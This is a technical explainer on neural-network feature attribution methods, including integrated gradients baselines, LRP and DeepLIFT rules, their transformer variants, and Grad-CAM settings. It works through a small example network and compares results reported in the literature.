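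Both scores for x2 describe the network correctly, and which one someone needs depends on the question. The 0.33 means that, averaged over the route, raising x2 slightly would raise the output. The −0.17 means that x2 lowered the output by being −0.5 instead of 0. Two packages with different defaults can give opposite signs under the same method name, so users have to know which version their software computes.

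### The dispute over baselines

The baseline is the most contentious choice. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed how much attributions depend on it by changing how the input is encoded. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 from both inputs of the example network, so that "on" becomes 0 and "off" becomes −1, and raises the bias from −1 to 2 to compensate. The network's outputs stay the same, and the plain gradient is still (2, 1). But the input (1, 1) is now encoded as (0, 0), so gradient times input gives (0, 0). Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also gives (0, 0), because the input now equals the baseline.

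Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on a network that classifies handwritten digits. After the shift, integrated gradients produced a different heat map with an all-zero baseline, but the same one with a baseline set to the darkest pixel value in the data. When they shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, both baselines failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat map although it had no effect on the prediction.

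They concluded that a reliable method should be unaffected by such shifts. That seems too harsh on integrated gradients, which gives the same scores if the baseline shifts along with the input. Affine scale invariance guarantees this, since the axiom covers adding a constant as well as rescaling. The heat maps changed because the rule for choosing the baseline, such as "all zeros", stayed the same but picked out a different image after the shift. This can easily happen by accident. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, subtracted the average image from their training images, so an all-zero baseline for their network is the average image, not a black one.

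Even when the baseline has a clear meaning, integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, because xi − x′i = 0. This happens however much the network depends on the feature. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that with a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit for the label "killer whale". The original paper accepted this because a baseline is meant to represent absent features, which a method shouldn't highlight. That defence works only if black means absent, but the black parts of a killer whale are present in the image.

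Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative baselines. A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail without introducing a special colour, but gives more weight to pixels that differ from their neighbours. An image as far as possible from the original has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the original and so hardly represents absence. Random noise has blind spots wherever it matches the photograph, though averaging over many random baselines removes most of them.

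Expected gradients takes this averaging furthest. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the baselines from the training data:

EGi(x) = average of (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)), over random x′ from the data and random α from 0 to 1

Each sample uses a new baseline and a new point on the path, so the method doesn't need a full integral for every baseline. The scores add up to the output minus the average output over the data. Sturmfels and colleagues found that they converge more slowly than the scores from integrated gradients.

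Averaging over baselines can change which feature scores highest. Suppose the example network's training data consist of (0, 0) and (1, 0) in equal numbers. For the input (1, 1), the first baseline gives (1.33, 0.67) and the second gives (0, 1), so expected gradients gives (0.67, 0.83). x1 has twice the score of x2 with the single baseline (0, 0), but a lower score than x2 after averaging, because x1 is already 1 in half of the data.

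Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, and it beat integrated gradients on 17. The margins were small, with typical scores of 3.73 against 3.67, while the plain gradient scored 0.10 on the same measure. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but this treats the benchmarks as independent, although they are variations on one procedure. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. Sturmfels and colleagues question whether the method avoids the choice of baseline, since the user has to choose a distribution instead.

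Research in 2026 has continued on both the baseline and the route. *FRInGe* (2026) states that the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail" and describes other proposals that build sets of baselines or weight candidate baselines. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists methods that change the route, such as gradually removing a blur or favouring points where the gradient is low. According to Sarpong and Commey, the route matters because a straight line from an all-zero baseline may begin among inputs unlike any in the training data, where training did not constrain the gradient.

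*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tests a new integration path on 500 ImageNet photographs with three baselines. It uses a measure called DiffID, which is higher when inserting or deleting the pixels that a method ranks highest has more effect on the network's output.

| Method | All zeros | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
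| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The new path scores far better with an all-zero baseline, but hardly better with a blurred one. Replacing the zeros with a blur nearly doubles the score of ordinary integrated gradients, which suggests that much of its low score is due to the default baseline. The results of such tests also depend on what the experimenter puts in place of the deleted pixels. In a similar test by Sturmfels and colleagues, the blurred baseline did especially well when they removed pixels by blurring them.

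*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) argues that dependence on a baseline can be an advantage rather than a defect, because an explicit baseline specifies the question that the scores answer. On this view, (1.33, 0.67) and (0, 1) each answer a clear question about the example network, while the question answered by their average is harder to put into words. The same paper warns that an average state may be a poor baseline if the system never passes through it. Some researchers now use more than one baseline. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), which explains networks that detect depression from brain recordings, uses both a flat zero signal and random noise with the mean and variance of real recordings. Scores against the zero signal measure what the presence of a signal contributed to the network's output, and scores against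 the noise measure what the signal's pattern over time contributed.

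## Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Unlike integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs no stated baseline, and it takes one backward pass instead of the usual dozens. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) describe the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the score for a label, which they call the relevance of the output unit. It divides this relevance among the units that feed the output unit, then divides each unit's share among the units one layer further back, and continues until the relevance reaches the input features.

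Bach and colleagues' main constraint is conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer should add up to the same total, the score f(x). Many ways of dividing the score satisfy this, and they present LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. They also applied it to an older kind of image classifier that isn't a neural network. When that classifier recognised aeroplanes, the heat maps suggested that blue sky contributed to the label.

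### The simple rule

Let zij = xi·wij be the contribution of input i to the weighted sum zj of unit j, which includes the bias. The simplest rule divides the unit's relevance Rj in proportion to these contributions:

Ri←j = (zij / zj) · Rj

An input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each. For the example network, ReLU(2·x1 + x2 − 1), at the input (1, 1), the calculation is:

1. The output is 2, so the unit's relevance is 2.
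2. The contributions are 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from the bias, which add up to 2.
3. The shares are therefore 2/2, 1/2 and −1/2.
4. Multiplying each share by the relevance of 2 gives x1 a score of 2, x2 a score of 1 and the bias −1.

The scores still sum to 2 if the bias is included, but the inputs' scores alone sum to 3. Bach and colleagues allow the user to redistribute the bias's share among the inputs, and splitting it equally gives (1.5, 0.5). *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) mentions another option, which is to leave the bias out of the division. The shares are then 2/3 and 1/3, and the scores are (1.33, 0.67). Software packages handle the bias differently, so they can give different scores under the same rule name.

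Gradient times input also gives the scores (2, 1), because the two methods are equivalent for ReLU units. Suppose that a unit's relevance equals its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, as it does for the output unit, where the gradient is 1. The simple rule multiplies this relevance by zij/zj. If the ReLU is on, the activation equals zj and cancels the denominator, leaving xi·wij times the gradient, which is the amount that this connection adds to gradient times input for xi. If the ReLU is off, both methods pass back nothing. The same relation then holds one layer further back, and so on down to the input.

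Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version. With a negligible stabilizer (explained below), LRP is an ordinary backward pass in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces each nonlinear function's slope. For ReLU, the two are equal. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derived the same equivalence in a different way. In a ReLU network, the simple rule therefore has all the weaknesses of gradient times input, including zero scores for saturated features. In general, LRP does differ from methods based on derivatives, as Bach and colleagues had stressed, because it doesn't require smooth functions.

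### The epsilon and alpha-beta rules

The simple rule divides by zj, so the shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.99, zj is 0.01 and the shares are 500 and −499. In a ReLU unit, the activation is also only 0.01, which keeps the relevance small. But a sigmoid unit returns about 0.5 for the same sum. If its relevance is also 0.5, its inputs get scores of 250 and −249.5.

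The epsilon rule limits this by adding a stabilizer, ε, with the same sign as zj:

Ri←j = zij / (zj + ε·sign(zj)) · Rj

With ε = 0.5, the two scores shrink to about 4.90 and −4.89, and the stabilizer absorbs nearly all of the unit's relevance. For the example network at (1, 1), the denominator rises from 2 to 2.5, so the scores fall from (2, 1) to (1.6, 0.8). A very large ε absorbs essentially all the relevance, while a very small one does little to limit the scores when the denominator is near zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful scores on networks with sigmoid units, because the relevance concentrated on a few features.

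The alpha-beta rule avoids the cancellation without a stabilizer by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

Ri←j = (α · zij⁺/zj⁺ + β · zij⁻/zj⁻) · Rj, where α + β = 1

Here zj⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions and zj⁻ the sum of the negative ones, with the bias included in the sum that matches its sign. The user can set how much weight the negative contributions receive. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores them, and the example network's scores are (1.33, 0.67). With α = 2 and β = −1, the scores are (2.67, 1.33), and the bias gets −2. A positive β can give negative contributions positive scores, because a negative contribution divided by a negative total is positive. With α and β both at 1/2, for example, the bias gets a score of +1, although it lowers the output.

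### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also assigns scores by working backward layer by layer, but it explains how the output differs from its value at a baseline input. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) run both the input and the baseline through the network and record every unit's activation for each. The scores must add up to the difference between the two outputs, which is the same requirement as completeness.

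For each step in the network, DeepLIFT computes a multiplier, the change in the result per unit of change in the input to that step. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is simply the weight. For a nonlinear function, the Rescale rule uses

m = (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

where z⁰ is the unit's weighted sum at the baseline. Multipliers combine in the same way as gradients, so one backward pass is enough.

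With the baseline (0, 0), the weighted sum of the example network rises from −1 to 2 while the output rises from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. The scores are (1.33, 0.67), the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods always agree for a single unit, because the Rescale multiplier is the average slope along the straight path. In a deeper network they can differ, since multiplying the average slopes of several layers is not the same as averaging their product. Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale approximates integrated gradients well in most cases, especially for simple models. The approximation failed in recurrent networks that multiply activations together, where Rescale doesn't satisfy completeness.

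Rescale also handles the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). With a baseline of 0, it gives x the full score of 1 at x = 2. It also avoids a sudden jump in the simple rule's scores. At (0.5, 0.01), the example network outputs only 0.01, but the simple rule gives x1 a score of 1 and offsets it with most of the bias's −1. At (0.5, −0.01), the ReLU is off and the simple rule gives x1 a score of 0. Between these two points, the Rescale score for x1 falls only from about 0.01 to 0.

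Rescale can still miss the contribution of an input whose effect another input cancels. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, it attributes the whole output to x1. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the changes that push a unit's weighted sum up from those that push it down. It measures the effect of each group with and without the other, and averages the two results. Each input in the example then gets 0.5.

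The example network shows the difference at (1, −0.5). Starting from the baseline sum of −1, the upward change of 2 raises the output by 1 if applied first, but by only 0.5 if applied after the downward change of 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The downward change has no effect if applied first and lowers the output by 0.5 if applied after the upward change, for an average of −0.25. SHAP also averages over orders, and DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT.

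| Rule | Scores at (1, 1) | Sum | Scores at (1, −0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | (2, 1) | 3 | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | (1, −0.25) | 0.75 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | (1.33, 0.67) | 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | (2.67, 1.33) | 4 | (1, −0.17) | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | (1.33, 0.67) | 2 | (0.67, −0.17) | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | (1.33, 0.67) | 2 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.5 |

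The output is 2 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (1, −0.5), so the attributions from three of the six rules sum to the output at both inputs. Those three rules give the same attributions at (1, 1) but three different sets of attributions at (1, −0.5).

Unlike integrated gradients, DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. When x2 ≤ 0, the example network has the same output as ReLU(ReLU(2·x1 − 1) + x2). At (1, −0.5), Rescale gives (0.67, −0.17) for the example network and (1, −0.5) for the second network. A method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish these networks, so here the division into model-driven and data-driven methods predicts something about the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave a similar pair of networks, considered the difference a failure of implementation invariance. Someone who wants an explanation to reflect the network's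 internal steps might reasonably consider it a merit.

To test DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues generated 200-letter DNA sequences and planted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. They trained a network to recognise, among other things, when both patterns were present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern no positive credit for that prediction, but RevealCancel never did. The planted patterns provide a better check than looking at heat maps, although the network could have learnt to use one pattern more than the other.

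The user also has to choose which output to explain. Classifiers usually end with a function that converts scores into probabilities. If the output is the sigmoid of x1 + x2 and the baseline is zero, x1 gets a contribution of 0.5 for the input (50, 0), but each input gets only 0.25 for (100, 100), because the output can't exceed 1. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the sum before this last function.

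### Choosing rules by layer

In the DNA experiment, the scores were least noisy with RevealCancel on the fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and Rescale on the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. A convolutional unit that doesn't fire may have received only noise, and Rescale gives that noise no credit. But on handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse.

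LRP users mix rules for similar reasons. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which explains networks that classify tissue images, uses the epsilon rule with ε = 1 on the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule on the convolutional layers. The epsilon rule keeps the sign of each contribution, which is useful near the output, where the network combines evidence for and against a label. In earlier layers, rules close to gradient times input produce the same speckled maps as plain gradients, and a rule that favours positive contributions reduces the noise.

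The gamma rule lets the user decide how strongly to favour them:

Ri←j = xi·(wij + γ·wij⁺) / Σk xk·(wkj + γ·wkj⁺) · Rj

Here wij⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0 this is the simple rule without the bias, and as γ grows, the negative weights lose their influence. The right value of γ depends on the network. Achtibat and colleagues use the gamma rule for vision transformers and the epsilon rule for language models, where they found no visible noise. They list tuning γ as one of the method's open problems. An explanation labelled only "LRP" is hard to reproduce because the label omits both the rules and the layers to which they apply.

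### Canonization

Some layers don't fit the rules as they stand. Batch normalization, for example, subtracts a mean from a unit's weighted sum and divides by a standard deviation, and both numbers stay fixed after training. Canonization merges such a layer into the one before it. If the original layer computes w·x + b, and batch normalization then subtracts μ, divides by σ, multiplies by g and adds h, a single layer with the following weight and bias gives the same result:

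w′ = g·w/σ and b′ = g·(b − μ)/σ + h

The example network could consist of the sum 4·x1 + 2·x2, followed by batch normalization with μ = 2 and σ = 2 (g = 1, h = 0) and a ReLU. Merging the first two steps gives back 2·x1 + x2 − 1 and leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes the epsilon rule's scores. With ε = 0.5, the merged network's scores at (1, 1) are (1.6, 0.8). Without merging, the rule applies twice. The normalization step passes back 3/2.5 of the relevance of 2, which is 2.4. The sum, whose value is 6, then passes 4/6.5 of this to x1 and 2/6.5 to x2, so the scores are (1.48, 0.74). If the software instead passes relevance through the normalization step unchanged, the sum distributes 2 rather than 2.4, and the scores are (1.23, 0.62).

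### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, create a harder problem. They split a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attention layer updates each token with a weighted average of values computed from the tokens:

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/√d) and O = A·V

V contains the values and A the attention weights. Q and K, the queries and keys, are also computed from the tokens, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The rules above assume that each product has one fixed factor, the weight, but in A·V both factors depend on the input. Transformers also normalize each token by its own mean and variance, which change with every input, so canonization cannot merge that step.

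Early adaptations of LRP to transformers covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, but did not propagate relevance back to the input tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), some early implementations skipped the blocks between attention layers.

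In 2022, Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation (CP-LRP), which treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance flows through the values. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, also sends relevance through the attention weights. It splits the relevance of each product in A·V equally between the weight and the value, then passes the weight's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Both methods pass relevance through the normalization step unchanged. A linear approximation at the input would instead assign more than 99% of it to a bias term.

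Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods by replacing parts of the input in order of their relevance scores, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The area between the two curves is larger if the parts that most affect the network's output have the highest scores.

| Method | Vision transformer (ViT-B-16), ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 |
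| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

For the vision transformer, almost all of the improvement comes from replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the ordinary layers. The new treatment of attention adds only 0.13, but it makes a much larger difference in the language model.

LRP also gives every internal unit a relevance score. Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to find a unit in the model that responds to text about cold. After they switched it off and amplified a unit associated with sweets, the model's completion placed ice bears in a candy store. This is direct evidence that the units affect the output, but it comes from a single hand-picked case.

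*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AttnLRP's rule of splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, grouping the factors as (2 × 3) × 4 gives them scores of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. Achtibat and colleagues' rule for a product of several factors would give 8 to each if the software treated the multiplication as one step. The scores therefore depend on where a programmer puts the brackets, which is harder to defend as part of a model's "reasoning" than a dependence on how its units are arranged.

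You et al. also compared CP-LRP and AttnLRP with leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time and records the change in the output. On BERT, an older language model, CP-LRP matched leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did, even though AttnLRP does better when tokens are removed cumulatively. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers. However, leave-one-out is an imperfect standard for scores that have to add up to the output. In the product 2 × 3 × 4, setting any factor to zero removes the whole 24, so leave-one-out gives the three factors a total of 72.

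Researchers haven't settled on one way to apply relevance propagation to transformers. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes DAVE, a 2026 method that again holds the attention weights fixed. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in models that handle both images and text. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that transformer versions also need to attribute relevance to token positions. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless count relevance propagation as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. The other, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the rest of the network.

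Each new architecture has usually needed its own code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) avoids this by defining rules for elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. Its software, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 networks. The main technical difficulty was that PyTorch, a common software framework, doesn't store the two inputs of an addition, because the gradient doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones dividing relevance at an addition until it has recovered the inputs from further back in the network.

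In a test similar to that of Achtibat and colleagues, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 on a vision transformer, against 0.10 for integrated gradients. The equal scores are unsurprising, since Lee and Millan Arias set DynamicLRP's rules to imitate AttnLRP on this model, with γ = 130 for convolutional layers and 0.001 for linear ones. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP, at 9.74 images per second against 6.02, but used more memory, at 1.6 GB against 0.96 GB. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, against 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP package.

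Supporting an operation doesn't determine which rule is right for it. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. If the example network adds its bias of −1 to a weighted sum of 3 as a separate step, the sum gets 1.5 of the relevance and the bias gets 0.5, so the inputs' scores are (1, 0.5). The bias gets positive relevance even though it lowered the output. In 2015, Bach and colleagues had used this kind of rule as an example of one that conserves relevance but gives an unrealistic explanation.

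## Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

A class activation map shows which regions of an image supported a label. Unlike relevance propagation, which traces a score back to the pixels, it stops at one of the network's convolutional layers. Such a layer often produces several hundred feature maps. Each is a small grid that records how strongly a learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel, appears at each place in the image. In VGG-16, the grids in the last convolutional layer have 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds roughly to a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

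### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed the method for networks that end in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map over all its cells, and the score for a label is a weighted sum of these averages. The class activation map applies the same weights to each cell before averaging:

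M(i, j) = Σ wk · Ak(i, j)

Here Ak(i, j) is the activation of feature map k at cell (i, j), and wk is the weight that connects the average of that feature map to the label. If the output layer has no bias, the average of M over all cells is the label's score. The map therefore divides the score among regions, much as a complete attribution divides it among features.

Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first has a 1 at top left, the second has a 2 at bottom right, and the other cells are zero. If the label's weights are 2 and −1, the class activation map has 2 at top left, −2 at bottom right and 0 in the other two cells. The map's average is 0, which equals the label's score, 2 × 1/4 − 1 × 2/4.

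AlexNet and VGG-16 end in several fully connected layers instead. These layers weight each cell separately and mix all the feature maps, so no feature map has a single weight wk. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with average pooling and retrained the networks. This usually lowered accuracy by 1–2 percentage points, but AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two convolutional layers to bring it down to 44.9%. The resulting map also explains the modified network, so it is little help in understanding why the original made its prediction.

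They also removed layers from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The modified network was worse at naming objects but better at locating them. Counting the five highest-scoring labels, its localization error was 43.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special architecture by taking the weights from the gradient. The method has five steps:

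1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and run the image through the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to every activation in that layer.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map to get its weight, αk = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Ak(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add up the results and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σ αk · Ak).
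5. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.

In the example, average pooling spreads each label weight over four cells, so the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 throughout the first feature map and −1/4 = −0.25 throughout the second. The weighted sum has 0.5 at top left and −0.5 at bottom right, and clipping leaves only the 0.5. The unclipped map equals the class activation map divided by the number of cells. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that this holds for all networks with this ending. The clipped map adds up to 0.5 although the label's score is 0, so Grad-CAM doesn't satisfy completeness.

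In other networks, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and step 3 discards those differences. Suppose the gradient for the first feature map is 2 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The average is still 0.5, so Grad-CAM highlights the top left, even though a slight change there would not affect the score. LayerCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient if that gradient is positive. The *Introduction* in the documentation for pytorch-grad-cam, a popular software package, recommends LayerCAM especially for earlier layers.

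Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well Grad-CAM locates objects by drawing a box around the largest region of the map above 15% of its maximum. On VGG-16, the localization error for the top label was 56.5%, against 57.2% for the class activation map on the modified VGG-16. They also compared both kinds of map with the effect of covering patches of the image (occlusion). Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for class activation maps. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful to the model, but the correlation is weak.

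A coarse map can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on new images. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%.

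### Choosing the layer

Later convolutional layers respond to larger and more meaningful parts of an object, while earlier ones often have finer grids but respond to local details such as edges. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localization got steadily worse at earlier layers. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports a similar result for brain scans, where maps from the earliest layer groups were diffuse and scored worse on all but one task. But the last layer's grid can be too coarse for thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues show one example where the map didn't highlight bicycles, which they attribute to the 14 by 14 grid.

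Not all software requires the user to choose the layer. According to TorchCAM's *torch cam* page, the package uses the last convolutional layer that still has a grid unless the user names another. Captum, a general explanation package for PyTorch, requires the user to name the layer.

### Clipping and rescaling

Selvaraju and colleagues clip negative values because these probably belong to other objects in the image. Most software then rescales the map so that its values run from 0 to 1. The most common formula, min–max, subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. The order and choice of these operations can change the example considerably:

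| Processing | Top left | Two empty cells | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Clipped | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clipped, then min–max | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Min–max without clipping | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Absolute values, divided by the maximum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without clipping, min–max scaling shows the two empty cells at half strength, although neither feature map is active there. Taking absolute values makes evidence against the label look as strong as evidence for it. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) lists absolute values among the usual ways to display attributions and warns that display choices can drastically change an explanation.

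When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the clipping, the localization error rose from 59.7% to 75.0%. They attributed the increase to negative values from other objects. That explanation seems incomplete, because negative cells fall below the threshold of 15% of the maximum with or without clipping. The error may have risen because their software also applied min–max scaling, which can raise the neutral background above the threshold, as in the example.

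*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) measured how rescaling affects unclipped class activation maps. Under min–max rescaling, a single very negative cell can brighten the whole map. If the bottom right cell in the example were −4.5 instead of −0.5, the empty cells would appear at 90% strength. In one of the paper's tests on photographs of birds, localization failed for almost every map with a minimum below −0.07.

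They compared four formulas, averaging the results over three networks. Higher scores mean that the map matches the object's position better:

| Rescaling | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 62.4 | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Divide by the maximum | 63.5 | 62.4 | 61.4 |
| Subtract the minimum, divide by the 90th percentile | 63.6 | 60.2 | 57.2 |
| Subtract a low or middling percentile, divide by the new maximum | 64.2 | 64.3 | 60.6 |

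The last formula is their own. They chose the percentile for ImageNet and the bird images using images with marked objects, which gave the formula some advantage.

The choice of formula can also reverse a comparison between networks. "Hide-and-seek" training covers random patches of training images so that the network learns to use more of the object. On the birds, it scored 60.6 with min–max, slightly below ordinary training at 61.1. When Kim and colleagues divided by the maximum instead, hide-and-seek led by 65.4 to 62.4. Dividing by the maximum no longer had an advantage over min–max once they set negative label weights to zero before forming the map. The best way to rescale therefore depends on how the software treats negative weights.

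Packages also use different formulas. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, uses min–max, whereas TimeXAI Group's *Source code for signxai.torch_signxai.methods_impl.grad_cam* clips the map and divides by the maximum without subtracting the minimum. The two formulas give the same result on a clipped map that contains a zero. But if the top left cell is 0.5 and the other three are 0.4, min–max turns them into 1 and 0, the same picture as the clipped example, while dividing by the maximum gives 1 and 0.8. The min–max picture therefore suggests that a single region mattered, when dividing by the maximum would suggest that the whole image did.

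Clipping negative values can also produce a map of all zeros. In *GradCam*, a PyTorch forum thread about such a map, one reply suggests that the gradients may have been mostly negative. It adds that clipping is optional in Captum, so a user could inspect the negative values.

Rescaling to a maximum of 1 also hides how strong the evidence is. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues presented this as robustness, but it also means that a map can look convincing for a label to which the network assigns almost no probability. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which makes maps for concepts instead of labels, reports a related problem: applying min–max scaling to each image separately made the maps much brighter on images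 that did not contain the concept.

### Enlarging the map

Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies each cell into a uniform block. Captum uses it by default for Guided Grad-CAM, a variant that multiplies the enlarged map by a finer, gradient-based one. According to Captum's documentation, this default also works for inputs that aren't two-dimensional images.

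Enlarging the clipped example to 4 by 4 pixels with nearest-neighbour interpolation gives a bright square of 2 by 2 pixels. With bilinear interpolation, the top row is 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 after rescaling, and the brightness also fades downwards. A box around the pixels above 15% of the maximum covers 2 by 2 pixels in the first case and 3 by 3 in the second, more than twice the area. The order of clipping and interpolation also matters. Clipping before bilinear interpolation leaves 9 of the 16 pixels above zero. Interpolating first leaves only 6, because the negative cell cancels part of the positive one.

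A smooth heat map can therefore look much more detailed than the grid it was enlarged from. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) used networks whose last layer had only 10 by 10 cells, and warns that a change in a single activation might alter much of the enlarged map. If that activation sets the maximum, rescaling also changes the brightness of every other region.

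Grad-CAM is still deterministic. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), two runs on the same skin image and network gave identical maps, whereas Kernel SHAP, which samples altered inputs, gave slightly different ones. In practice, it is difficult to find out which settings produced a published map. Direct comparisons of Grad-CAM packages are also hard to find. For example, *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) compares Grad-CAM maps from two networks and examines the influence of computing infrastructure, but does not compare packages.

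### Vision transformers

Researchers have more settings to choose when they apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a token. Many add a classification token, which they use to make the prediction. The tokens form a list, so the user has to remove any classification token and arrange the rest in a grid that matches the positions of the patches. Attention also mixes information between tokens, so a token in a late layer may no longer mainly describe its own patch.

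*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six places in each layer from which a user could take the activations. The weights can come from the average gradient of the patch tokens or from the gradient of the classification token. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with 12 layers, therefore has 12 × 6 × 2 = 144 possible maps for one image and label. For a photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank, because the classifier uses only the classification token and the patch tokens no longer affect the score.

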